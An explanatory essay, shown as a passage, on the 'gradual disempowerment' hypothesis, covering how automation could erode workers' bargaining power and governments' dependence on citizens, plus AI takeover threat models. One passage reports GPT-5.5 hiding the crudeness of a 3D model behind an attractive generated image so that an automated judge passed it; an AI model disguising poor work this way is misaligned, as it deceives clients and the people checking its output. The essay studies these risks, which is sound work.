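# How full automation and engagement-optimising algorithms could reduce human influence over culture and politics

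## How people influence the economy, culture and the state

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over an economy, a culture or a state that happens when artificial intelligence replaces people in many small, locally sensible steps, with no seizure of power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the hypothesis in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They observe that large institutions have served people tolerably well partly because those institutions could not run without people: firms needed workers, and governments needed taxpayers. Under maximal automation, in which machines do nearly all economically useful work, including management, administration and creative work, that need would mostly disappear. The hypothesis is that people's influence would then shrink too, even if every AI system did exactly what its operators told it to do.

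Human influence is the degree to which people's wants and actions change what an economy, a culture or a state produces. It differs from welfare, since a prisoner with a kind warden may eat well but have no say in how the prison is run.

### Explicit control and implicit alignment

Explicit control is influence that people exert on purpose. A bus driver exerts it when she buys one brand of coffee instead of another, joins a strike over cuts to overtime pay, votes against a mayor who wants to close her depot, or teaches her children the songs she grew up with.

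The rest of her influence does not depend on her intentions. Buses need drivers, so the company has to offer wages and shifts that drivers will accept. The government taxes her pay and relies on people like her to staff its offices and obey its laws, which gives it a reason to keep her healthy, educated and reasonably content. Her habits also shape culture. A recipe or a turn of phrase lasts only while people find it worth repeating, and a practice that ruined everyone who took it up would soon die out because too few people would be left to pass it on. Implicit alignment is the tendency of a system to serve people because it cannot run without their labour, thought or cooperation.

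In practice, explicit control often depends on institutions needing people's work and cooperation. A strike by bus drivers is a form of explicit control, but it works only because the company needs drivers. Once the company runs driverless buses, the former drivers can still picket the depot, but the buses will still run on schedule. Votes have legal force, but a defeated government also accepts the result partly because clerks, police and taxpayers could stop cooperating if it didn't. People disagree about how much of a vote's force comes from law and how much from that threat. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, provide relevant evidence.

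Pensioners can influence companies and government offices without doing paid work. A retired driver, for example, still votes, spends money and complains to some effect. But he lives among workers, and the same companies and offices stay answerable because they need those workers. A central question about full automation is whether people would have as much influence if nobody worked.

### The argument in six claims

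Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on six claims. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, restates them in plain language. Slightly condensed, they are:

1. Large societal systems, such as economies and governments, roughly serve human interests.
2. Several things keep them that way, among them voting, consumer demand and the systems' reliance on human labour and thinking.
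3. Systems that rely less on human labour and thinking, and more on capable AI, will serve human interests less well.
4. AI systems may win key roles from people partly because they pursue their instructions more ruthlessly, which could pull the systems further from human interests.
5. When one system stops serving people, others become likelier to follow, as when powerful companies sway a government.
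6. People could therefore lose influence gradually, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case die out.

Premise 1 depends on the word "roughly". 80,000 Hours grants that societies wage wars and poison rivers, and bases the premise on the net result, which is a larger, richer and longer-lived population. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, reports that almost 6 billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and over 800 million live on less than $3 a day. Elections, the best-known instrument of explicit control, are therefore already missing or broken for most of humanity. Where life has improved without free elections, something other than voting must have helped. That could be implicit alignment, but it could also be trade or better medicine.

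Premise 3 is the most vulnerable part of the argument. If voting and consumer demand also hold institutions in place, as premise 2 states, then automation removes only one of several supports, and the conclusion follows only if the others are too weak on their own. They might be, because the force of explicit control depends partly on the need for people's work, as the bus strike suggests. That has to be shown separately for each system. The argument about workers' bargaining power and wages tests it for the economy, the comparison with states that do not need their citizens' taxes tests it for government, and the argument about machine-made culture tests it for ideas and habits. The argument about convenience and safety applies the same reasoning to friends and neighbours, who also attend to one another partly out of need.

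The other premises need different tests. The software that orders social media feeds, known as recommender systems, has been optimised for narrow numerical targets for years, so studying what it optimises and whether it changes what people want is the closest thing to a test of premise 4. Kulveit and colleagues use premise 5, that trouble spreads from one system to the next, to answer the objection that people would notice the problem and stop it. They argue that voters might try to protect human jobs through the state, but that companies that profit from replacing workers will spend part of the profit on shaping policy and public opinion. Whether that happens, or whether the losses provoke a correction, is a question for history and political science. Premise 6 combines a prediction with a value judgement, and people dispute the value judgement because they disagree about whether giving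 up influence by choice is a loss.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, people stay well off or become richer while their share of influence shrinks. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which people decide how to spend 60 and automated firms reinvest the other 40 without human input. If output then grows to 1,000 and the people's part doubles to 120, everyone can be twice as rich, but people's share of control over what gets made falls from 60 per cent to 12. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs or freedoms.

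Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute losses of influence in each of the three systems. The distinction matters because many people would accept a relative loss, but nobody would accept an absolute one. A bus driver who loses her job to a machine and receives a comfortable stipend has suffered a relative loss. If the stipend stops, she can no longer strike and the treasury no longer depends on her taxes, so she has to rely on her vote and any goodwill left among the people or machines in charge. A relative loss need not lead to an absolute one, but it removes some of the means of preventing it.

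Neither kind of loss has to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to civilisational collapse, raises the possibility that people might stay numerous and prosperous while losing any meaningful say over civilisation's direction. It classes this as an existential catastrophe only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence, so evidence of more automation is not enough. The analysis represents effective human agency as a number from 0 to 1. This number does not show how influence is spread among people or which decisions they can still contest, so two societies with the same score could have very different prospects of recovery.

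### Takeover, misuse and concentrated power

The more familiar fear is an AI takeover. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, traces it to a 1951 lecture in which Alan Turing said he expected machines eventually "to take control". Russell describes how this could happen: people give a highly capable machine a fixed objective but specify it badly, and the machine acts in advance to stop anyone from interfering. Unlike such a takeover, gradual disempowerment does not require an identifiable culprit with the wrong goals. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in August 2025 that humanity could lose control of its future even if engineers solved the alignment problem, so that AI systems faithfully followed their operators' goals. Duvenaud put the probability that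 much of what humanity values will have been destroyed by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. In its assessment of the same hypothesis, 80,000 Hours gives no figure and describes itself as very uncertain.

Deliberate misuse also has a culprit, such as a fraudster or a government that spies on its critics. Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone doing something most people would object to. A transit company might buy driverless buses because they cost less and crash less, and a ministry might automate benefit claims to clear a backlog. 80,000 Hours imagines a later stage in which company directors overrule their AI's advice and the share price falls because the AI had the better strategy.

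Power concentration is harder to separate from gradual disempowerment. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, described its extreme form to Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 as a small elite gaining de facto control over the world's political and economic decisions. Some people win under power concentration, while everyone, including company owners, loses if gradual disempowerment runs its full course. The early stages could still look identical, because the first firms and politicians to adopt AI benefit from it. Hadshar also counts gradual dynamics, alongside deliberate power grabs, among the routes to concentration. The remedies differ, because breaking up a dominant company spreads control among more owners but doesn't help if none of them can steer what they own.

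### Where the idea came from

In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander coined the term "ascended economy" for a self-contained network of firms that runs without people and gradually stops reflecting their values.

In *What failure looks like* (March 2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how people could lose influence gradually. Anyone who wants a voter called Bob to vote for Alice can try many methods of persuasion and keep what works, because the result is easy to measure. There is no quick way to measure whether someone has helped Bob find out if Alice would bring about the society he wants. Machine learning can search through far more strategies than people can, so it speeds up progress on measurable goals more than on others. Police forces reduce reported crime and companies raise profits, but these figures become worse measures of what they were meant to represent. Christiano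 expected people to grow richer for a while, and thought there might be no point at which everyone agreed that something had gone wrong. He called this ending with a "whimper". The essay also describes a "bang", in which AI systems that seek influence suddenly stop cooperating, which is closer to a takeover.

In 2021, Andrew Critch made competition central to the discussion with *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In his story, software becomes able to manage companies, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The automated firms trade more and more with one another, and their workers leave with generous retirement packages. Goods become so cheap that antitrust regulators, who look for harm to consumers, find none. Much later, the firms use up the farmland and drinking water that people, unlike machines, need, and people's relative disempowerment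 becomes absolute.

Critch then retells the story with engineers replaced before managers, and again with banks and regulators that try to keep up. Both versions end the same way. He infers that the pressure to produce drives the process, and that shutting down or correcting any single company would not halt it. The retellings illustrate this inference but don't test it, because Critch chose the versions, and governments fail to restrain the firms in all of them.

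In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues combined these ideas and extended them to culture and the state. They presented the argument that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. By October 2026, CBS News had covered it for the general public in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

### Recommender systems

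A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user sees, usually by predicting how the user will respond. When the bus driver posts a photograph of her depot, this software determines which of her friends see it and how far down their screens it appears. Its target is often engagement, meaning measured behaviour such as clicks, replies, watch time and return visits. These systems matter here because they are automated, already stand between people at very large scale, and do a job that editors, shopkeepers and acquaintances used to do. In a passage from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, quoted in Philosophies of Life's *Algorithms that change us*, Russell wrote that the algorithms are not very intelligent, yet they "directly influence billions of people", and that one built to maximise clicks will learn to change its users' preferences so that their clicks become easier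 to predict.

That last step is a claim about how software affects people's minds, and it needs its own evidence. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) argue more narrowly that a recommender trained to maximise long-term results has an incentive to shift preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. That incentive alone does not show that preferences have shifted. *Memetic Capture* (2026), which treats culture as where the whole process starts, goes much further and states that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised political discourse and shifted election results. It cites only one work for this, from 2014.

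### A forecast with some measured parts

The full sequence from automation to lost human influence is a forecast, since nobody has observed an economy in which machines do nearly all the work. Critics such as Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, object that the forecast includes the feedback that would speed the process up but omits the resistance that would slow it down. Researchers have measured individual steps in the sequence, and in some cases only related effects.

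*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Douglas and Duvenaud, reports one of the largest such measurements. The researchers used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude for their potential to lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. They rated potential because a transcript seldom shows what a person values or did next. The most common severe problem was severe potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more approval than average.

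Sharma and colleagues describe a possible link between these individual cases and the larger forecast. They think people will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If such teams work faster but express values that differ slightly from those of their human members, important work could drift away from what people want. The study did not observe this happening. The researchers also distinguish what they measured from whether the world conforms to a person's values. The bus driver may see her situation accurately and act on her own convictions, and still be unable to change the timetable.

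## What maximal automation does to workers' bargaining power

Workers have bargaining power because their employers lose something when they stop working. If bus drivers strike, the company loses fares every day, and at some point a pay rise costs less than the strike. Under maximal automation, nearly every employer could withstand a strike.

Maximal automation goes much further than task automation, in which a machine takes over part of a job. When ticket machines took over fare collection, buses still needed drivers. Maximal automation also differs from high unemployment. In 1933 about a quarter of American workers had no job, but farms and railways could not have run without the rest. Maximal automation could even coexist with full employment, if people worked for very low wages or in jobs that customers enjoyed but the economy could do without.

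A better test of automation than the number of jobs is how far output would fall if people stopped working. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) applies this test to a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning the ability to do all valuable work with computers. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of today's workers stopped working, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". By this test, if a director signs off every decision an AI system makes but the company would do just as well without her signature, machines are already doing the work, even though she still has a job and a salary.

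### Why earlier machines left work for people

Suppose a machine makes weaving ten times cheaper. Cloth falls in price, so people buy more of it and have money left over for other things. Demand then rises for work the machine can't do, such as sewing and selling clothes, and displaced weavers can move into it, though often after years of hardship. Largely because of such shifts, the labour share (the part of national income paid to workers rather than owners of capital) held up despite extensive mechanisation. Kulveit and colleagues note that in the United States it has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century.

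In this account, past machines either made people more productive or took over narrow tasks. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still has to decide what to calculate. AI systems increasingly decide what to do as well as doing it.

The old pattern of new jobs replacing automated ones will end only if machines can do the new jobs too. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) gives a reason to think they might. It breaks jobs down into very small operations, such as recalling a theory or reading the expression on a student's face. At this level, a new job is mostly a new combination of old operations. Prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI systems, consists of deciding on a goal, drafting a text, reading the result and judging it, all of which people did before. If machines can perform every operation, they can take over a new job as soon as someone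 invents it.

Machines must also be plentiful. Economists often answer fears of automation with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage: two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. By analogy, people should always find something worth doing alongside superior machines. Restrepo agrees that they might, but argues that the principle does little for their pay. The stock of machines grows every year, while the number of people hardly does. If machines left some essential task entirely to people, that task would hold back everything else, and it would soon be profitable to automate it too. People could keep working alongside the machines, but the cost of the machines would then set the wage.

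### Wages that rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh model this by assuming that output requires many tasks, and that more of one task is a poor replacement for another. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises as computing gets cheaper. Each advance affects wages in two opposite ways. Total output grows, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but people also crowd into fewer tasks, which makes each extra worker less valuable. The effect of growth is larger early on, but the effect of crowding later overtakes it.

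The turning point depends on how much capital there is for each worker. Let K/L be that amount, counted in units that can each do as much as one worker, and let Φ be the fraction of tasks that machines can do. Labour stays scarce, and earns more than a unit of capital does, as long as

K/L > Φ / (1 − Φ).

With ten units of capital per worker, labour stops being scarce when machines can do ten elevenths of all tasks, or about 91 per cent. Korinek and Suh work through a case in which the tasks are especially hard to substitute for one another. If the wage starts at 1, their formula puts it at about 2.4 when machines can do half the tasks and about 6.7 when they can do 83 per cent. Someone watching wages up to that point would conclude that automation was good for workers. Between 83 and 91 per cent, however, the wage falls back to 1 and workers' share of income drops from 78 per cent to 9 per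 cent.

That calculation holds the amount of capital fixed, but automation makes investment more profitable, and a larger stock of machines makes workers scarce again. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios, each starting from a labour share of 66 per cent.

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
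| Business as usual | They take over 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, and some always remain | Rise by about 2 per cent a year |
| Full automation in 20 years | Everything, after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Full automation in 5 years | Everything, after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks go quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

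The 20 and 5 years are assumptions, taken from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023. The model is more useful for showing what wages depend on. With the numbers Korinek and Suh chose, if some tasks always remain too complex for machines, wages keep growing in the long run as long as the stock of those tasks shrinks by less than 18 per cent a year. If those tasks run out, wages fall to what a unit of capital earns, however much people save and invest. Output then grows by 18 per cent a year, but wages don't grow.

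The outlook is worse when production also depends on a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. When a tenth of income goes to the owners of such a resource, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after about 25 years.

In this model, wages collapse before workers lose all their bargaining power. Suppose there are again ten units of capital per worker and machines can do 95 per cent of tasks. Wages have already collapsed, and by the same formula employers could lose almost half their workers while output fell by only about 4 per cent. But some tasks still need people, so if many more than half walked out, labour would become scarce again and wages would rise sharply. A general strike might therefore succeed where a strike at one bus depot would fail. For a period, badly paid workers could still bring the economy to a halt if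 most of them acted together.

### Wages that survive while the labour share vanishes

Restrepo is more optimistic about wages but more pessimistic about workers' importance. The chapter distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay the same size without limiting growth. Restrepo suggests that supplementary work might include crafts, hospitality and the work of judges. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, alone or alongside people, but they may never take over some supplementary work because the computing power would be worth more elsewhere.

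A person's wage then settles at or below the cost of the computing power that could replace her. It stays above zero because computing power is never free. In the simplest case, where machines do some of every kind of work, total output comes to

output = A × (computing power + computing power needed to replace all human work),

where A is what a unit of computing power produces. Before AGI, people and machines multiply each other's output, so an economy without people produces nothing. In this equation they only add to it. If everyone went on strike, the economy would lose an amount equal to their wages and carry on.

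The labour share can't exceed the human share of the combined computing capacity of brains and computers, which tends to zero as computing grows. Restrepo puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second and that of one brain at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸, and cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. On those figures the human share is still far from zero, because even at the lowest estimate for a brain, 8 billion people have some 80,000 times the capacity of all the computers. The comparison is crude, because an AI system may need far more or far less computation than a brain for the same job.

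Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If a typical group of them moved to a zone without AGI, they could produce what they used to produce. If they had been earning less than that in the AGI economy, their departure would raise total output, which can't happen in an economy that already puts everyone to their most productive use.

In *Discussion*, a published comment on the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that this applies to today's workers, because Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's workers would move from partial to full automation. They also point out that scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could limit growth. Restrepo accepts that the argument about the zone fails if its inhabitants have to compete with machines for finite resources, but expects AGI to expand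 the supply of land and energy as well. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* relies on diminishing returns, meaning that each additional worker, human or artificial, adds less when the stock of other resources is fixed. The disagreement over whether wages would stagnate or fall below subsistence is therefore largely about whether anything besides labour and computing stays scarce. All of these economists expect labour's share of income to shrink if machines can do everything.

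How wages change also depends on what limits automation. Restrepo expects them to adjust smoothly if the limit is computing power. If the limit is the invention of new methods, a group of workers can become very well paid because theirs is the last task nobody can automate, then lose that premium at once when somebody automates it.

### A worked example

If national income is 100 and the labour share is 60 per cent, wages total 60. Now suppose the labour share falls to 5 per cent.

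| | Today | Income triples | Income grows twentyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 300 | 2,000 |
| Labour share | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| Total wages | 60 | 15 | 100 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 285 | 1,900 |

Wages stay the same if the economy's total income grows twelvefold. If total income only triples, workers lose three quarters of their pay, and those with no other income may be unable to pay for food and housing, which is absolute disempowerment. If total income grows twentyfold, workers earn two thirds more than before, and their loss is only relative.

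Workers have the same bargaining power in both futures. If the output of people and machines simply adds together, a strike by every worker would cut the economy's income by 5 per cent in either case. The better-paid workers would have more to live on during the strike but would be no more likely to win it. Workers' spending would also direct less of the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, and most of that money reaches consumers as wages.

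### The pressures to automate

Kulveit and colleagues expect it to become expensive for employers to keep staff out of loyalty. If AI makes better and faster choices about suppliers and investments, a company that has people check each choice will fall behind one that doesn't. The gap widens because AI systems can be copied. A new bus driver needs months of training, whereas a company that has one working driving system can put it in every bus it owns for the price of the hardware. Automating work could also be very lucrative. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, described its potential market as the world's entire wage bill. Its launch statement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize*, put that bill at around $60 trillion a year, including $18 trillion in the United States.

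The law currently adds to the pressure to automate. Employers have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions and follow safety rules for the people they hire, while using an AI system carries few comparable costs. Legislators could change this, so the law is a weaker reason than competition to think automation is unstoppable.

The last pressure comes from expectations about AI. If students believe that AI will soon do the accounts, fewer of them will train as accountants. Firms that would have preferred a human accountant then can't find one and buy AI software instead. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as a self-reinforcing cycle but don't estimate how strong it is.

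### The case for full automation

Mechanize's founders accept most of this and welcome it. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that societies have little choice about which technologies they develop. They point out that Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and that lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. On their view, societies can suppress a technology only when something else does the job nearly as well. Countries could give up nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but many built nuclear weapons because these had no comparable substitute. Tools that merely assist workers would lose out to full automation for a similar reason. A cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a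 time, while a manufacturer can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once.

The historical cases show that inventions tend to arrive once they become possible. They are much weaker evidence about how fast a society has to adopt an invention or who has to own it, which are the questions that matter for bargaining power. The essay accepts that people can delay or regulate a technology. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that societies can steer by developing some technologies ahead of others. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objects that the essay ignores how humanity might get better at acting deliberately. Neither reply removes the competitive pressure, and Kulveit's own theory depends on that pressure.

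The founders' case that full automation is desirable relies on people having income other than wages. Their second essay, *Life after work* (2025), predicts that wages will collapse, perhaps below subsistence, while most people become much richer through investments, property and government payments. Children once worked on farms and in factories, but as machines made families richer, parents sent them to school instead. Over a century, public social spending in developed countries has risen from single-digit percentages of national income to between 15 and 35 per cent. The essay treats a tenfold rise in output as a very conservative estimate, and calculates that with proportional tax revenue the United States could pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. In the worked example, a tenfold rise with a labour share of 5 per cent would leave total wages at 50, below their starting level of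 60, so much of most people's gain would have to come from these payments.

The example of children partly supports the founders' case. Children have no bargaining power and mostly live well, which shows that people can prosper without being needed for their work. But children live on the income of parents and taxpayers who do have bargaining power. Welfare spending also grew while states needed healthy workers and soldiers, so its growth can't show what states will do when they no longer need them.

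The essay's other comparison is Qatar, where citizens make up about 6 per cent of the workforce and receive most of the welfare benefits, including minimum pensions worth over $5,700 a month. Barnett and colleagues expect humanity to be in the position of the citizens, with machines as the migrant workers. The comparison also exposes a weakness in the theory of gradual disempowerment. Migrants do nearly all the work in Qatar but can't claim most of the benefits, so being needed hasn't been enough to get workers a fair share. Employers can depend on workers as a group and still pay them little if each one is easy to replace.

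### Why unemployment stayed low in 2026

The Remote Labor Index measures how much real freelance work AI systems can do. Its projects include architecture, animation, data analysis and web applications, and a paid professional has already completed each one. Human evaluators judge whether a paying client would find the AI's version at least as good. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes improvements in coding, reasoning and vision, so the best systems could probably do more of this work by then.

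In the same month, American unemployment was 4.0 per cent. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, quotes an economist who described the economy as "at or very near full employment".

The two figures differ partly because they count different things. The index covers only projects delivered as computer files, which leaves out nursing, plumbing and driving buses. Most jobs also combine many tasks, and the tasks AI fails at follow no simple pattern. The Center for AI Safety found that AI is no less likely to succeed at projects that take people longer. Current models finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't do some tasks that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music. A firm therefore still needs an employee whose job includes both kinds of task.

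Somebody also has to find out which projects went wrong. The Center built an automated judge, tuned it on older models and then tested it on two newer ones. It passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an attractive picture from an image generator to hide how crude its 3D model of a bathroom was. A checker would discover this only by opening the 3D model. As long as clients need people for such checks, better AI creates some work as well as removing it.

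Cost can delay automation long after it becomes possible. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that, in jobs computer vision could already do, human workers would stay cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. This may not hold for office work. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center capped spending on Fable 5 at $150 a project, less than many professionals charge for a day.

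The unemployment rate would be a poor warning signal because it counts only people who are looking for work. Rainey reports that the American labour force shrank by about a million over the year to November 2026, that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, and that hourly wages rose by 3 per cent while prices rose by 3.7 per cent. None of this is clear evidence that AI is replacing workers. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the slowdown in hiring to interest rates and inflation, and investment in AI helped manufacturers add 13,000 jobs. In the models of Korinek and Suh and of Restrepo, everyone who wants work has it throughout, and the harm is to wages and the labour share. One would expect low unemployment in 2026 both if AI never automated most work and if these were the early years of a process that ended in full automation.

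### Whether owning the machines would be enough

In all of these models, someone receives the income that workers lose. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that the recipients will be human. People own the capital today, and they can have AI systems invest it for them. If AI systems don't earn wages, all income from their work goes to their owners. If they do, competition from cheap copies will push those wages down towards the cost of running the machines, and governments could tax whatever is left. Davidson also sees no competitive reason for AI systems to own property themselves, because an owner who tells an AI to make as much money as possible and never checks on it can compete just as well as a rival whose AI keeps the profits.

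Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of people would own much, and that this would strongly concentrate economic power. His is a good argument against the claim that all people would lose influence, but it offers much less to people who own little, such as the bus driver.

According to the Federal Reserve's accounts of household wealth, the richest tenth of American households hold nearly nine tenths of all company shares and mutual funds, and the poorer half hold about 1 per cent. If the poorer half earns a quarter of all wages and receives 1 per cent of income from capital, it starts with 15.4 out of 100 in the worked example. If national income then triples and the labour share falls to 5 per cent, the poorer half becomes much poorer, with 6.6 out of 300. If income grows twentyfold with the same fall in the labour share, it becomes much richer, with 44 out of 2,000. In both cases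 its share of national income falls from about 15 per cent to about 2. Barnett and colleagues may be right that even small holdings would pay for a comfortable life if growth were fast enough, but those holdings would still give most people very little say over what the economy produced. Home ownership is more widespread than share ownership, but it doesn't give people a vote in a company.

Kulveit, replying on the same page, doubts that ownership would protect even the people who have it. Small investors usually invest in the stock market as a whole, which works badly if most of the growth happens in unlisted firms. A commenter writing on Kulveit's behalf added that most Americans and Canadians at that time had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. People can buy shares when such a company lists, but by then early backers have taken much of the gain. Davidson's defenders could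 correctly answer that this restricts AI investors as much as human ones, which again suggests that the gains would go to a few rich people rather than to machines.

Kulveit's second point is that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. Davidson replied that this is already true and asked why it would matter more once wages were gone. It would matter more because people could no longer work to replace what they lost. A driver who loses her savings can earn more, but under maximal automation everyone would be in the position of a pensioner, who may go hungry if he loses his pension.

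The third point is that someone can own money in name but have no say over it. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king now has almost no influence over what it collects or how the money is spent. Centuries ago, kings had a good deal of influence over both. Another commenter objected that English kings didn't lose their powers quietly. Parliament's side beheaded one, and his son James II lost the throne. The objection weakens the analogy, since it suggests that owners would notice and fight. Yet ordinary shareholders already leave nearly every decision to managers, though nobody overthrew them. If AI systems managed the companies as well as the investments, an owner could keep getting richer without controlling either.

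### Basic income and shared ownership

The simplest remedy is a universal basic income funded by the profits of automation. It would prevent absolute disempowerment while the payments lasted but, like the bus driver's stipend, it would not restore bargaining power. Whether a government kept paying people whose work and taxes it didn't need would depend on politics.

Shared ownership is meant to make people less dependent on each year's government budget. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing the income from it. Davidson proposes that the state tax AI once to give everybody some capital, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. If people could spend the capital, those in debt would sell, and ownership would soon be as concentrated as before. A government could still confiscate every citizen's shares, but that would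 be harder than trimming a benefit. Voting shares would also give people some explicit control over companies, if they used it, but Davidson's sketch deals only with income.

Korinek and Suh consider a different approach, in which society reserves some jobs, such as priest and judge, for people even though machines could do them. If there are enough such jobs, labour stays scarce and wages keep growing after full automation becomes technically possible. Slowing automation has a similar effect. Both policies forgo a growing fraction of the output that machines could have produced, and both last only as long as the law behind them. But unlike a basic income or a dividend, they leave people with work that others would miss if it stopped.

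## Whether governments answer to people they do not need

Whether a government would keep up a basic income, or a law reserving jobs for people, once it no longer needed their work and taxes depends on why governments look after people at all. The answer that Kulveit and colleagues give comes down to four claims:

1. Rulers grant rights and services largely because they depend on people for taxes, soldiers, officials and everyday compliance.
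2. AI could end each of these dependences.
3. Nothing else would keep rulers as attentive as they are now.
4. Governments would therefore respond less to what people want.

The third claim is the weakest, because elections, courts and habit might keep a government responsive to people even after it no longer needs them.

### What rulers have needed people for

Charles I ruled England without a parliament for eleven years, until a war with the Scots left him short of money in 1640. The parliament he then had to call made him accept a law requiring parliaments to meet at least every three years, and it abolished a tax he had raised without parliament's consent. The sociologist Charles Tilly saw a general pattern in which European rulers could not pay for increasingly expensive wars with the income from their own lands, so they taxed their subjects more widely, and the subjects resisted until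 they got something in return.

The political scientist John Waterbury found little evidence of this pattern in the Middle East, where heavy taxation set off revolts but did not lead to pressure for democracy. Taxes give people something to withhold, but people may not use it to win a say in government. If AI firms produced most of a country's income, citizens would have much less to withhold, and the treasury would lose little revenue when a citizen fell ill or left school early.

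Military service has given people a similar claim. During the Vietnam War, Americans argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote, and in 1971 the United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18. Black Americans had fought in both world wars, but southern states kept most Black residents from voting until the 1960s. Their service strengthened their case for the vote, but they also needed a mass movement to win it.

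Soldiers can also refuse orders. During Russia's February Revolution of 1917, troops in Petrograd fired on demonstrators. The next morning, men from one of the regiments responsible mutinied. Most of the garrison joined them, and the tsar abdicated within a week. Refusal doesn't always work. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The authorities imprisoned him, other commanders obeyed, and troops killed at least several hundred people.

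Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which security forces restrain a government. The government can't do too much harm to the part of the population its soldiers come from, and individual soldiers can use their own judgement. Rulers have found ways around both restraints. Bahrain's monarchy recruits many of its police abroad, and in 2011 they helped put down an uprising by a large part of the citizenry. Autonomous weapons would weaken these restraints further. They would still need technicians, at least for a time, and a mutiny among them could be decisive. But a ruler would then have to keep only a small group of specialists content, instead of a large army and its soldiers' families.

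Governments also need officials to carry out their orders. When Wolfgang Kapp and a group of officers seized Berlin in March 1920, senior civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused to give him money and a general strike shut down the city. Kapp fled after four days. An AI system running the same ministries might have obeyed whoever controlled it. Designers could make such a system refuse unlawful orders, perhaps more reliably than people do, but they would be selling it to the government whose orders it was meant to refuse.

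Governments also depend on people to comply, though this is the least visible form of dependence. Margaret Thatcher's government introduced the poll tax, a flat local tax on every adult, in Scotland in 1989 and in England and Wales a year later. Millions of people didn't pay, the courts filled up with cases, and in 1991 the government announced that it would scrap the tax. Software that can take money directly from bank accounts need not be overwhelmed by enforcement on that scale, as people were. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI surveillance to let governments predict unrest and stop it before it threatens them.

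Most of these cases are famous because withholding cooperation worked, so they are weak evidence of how often it works. Comparing many countries is a better test, and differences in oil revenue make such a comparison possible.

### Oil and democracy

A government that lives on oil revenue doesn't need much tax from its citizens. If the first claim is right, such rentier states should be less democratic than other countries of similar wealth.

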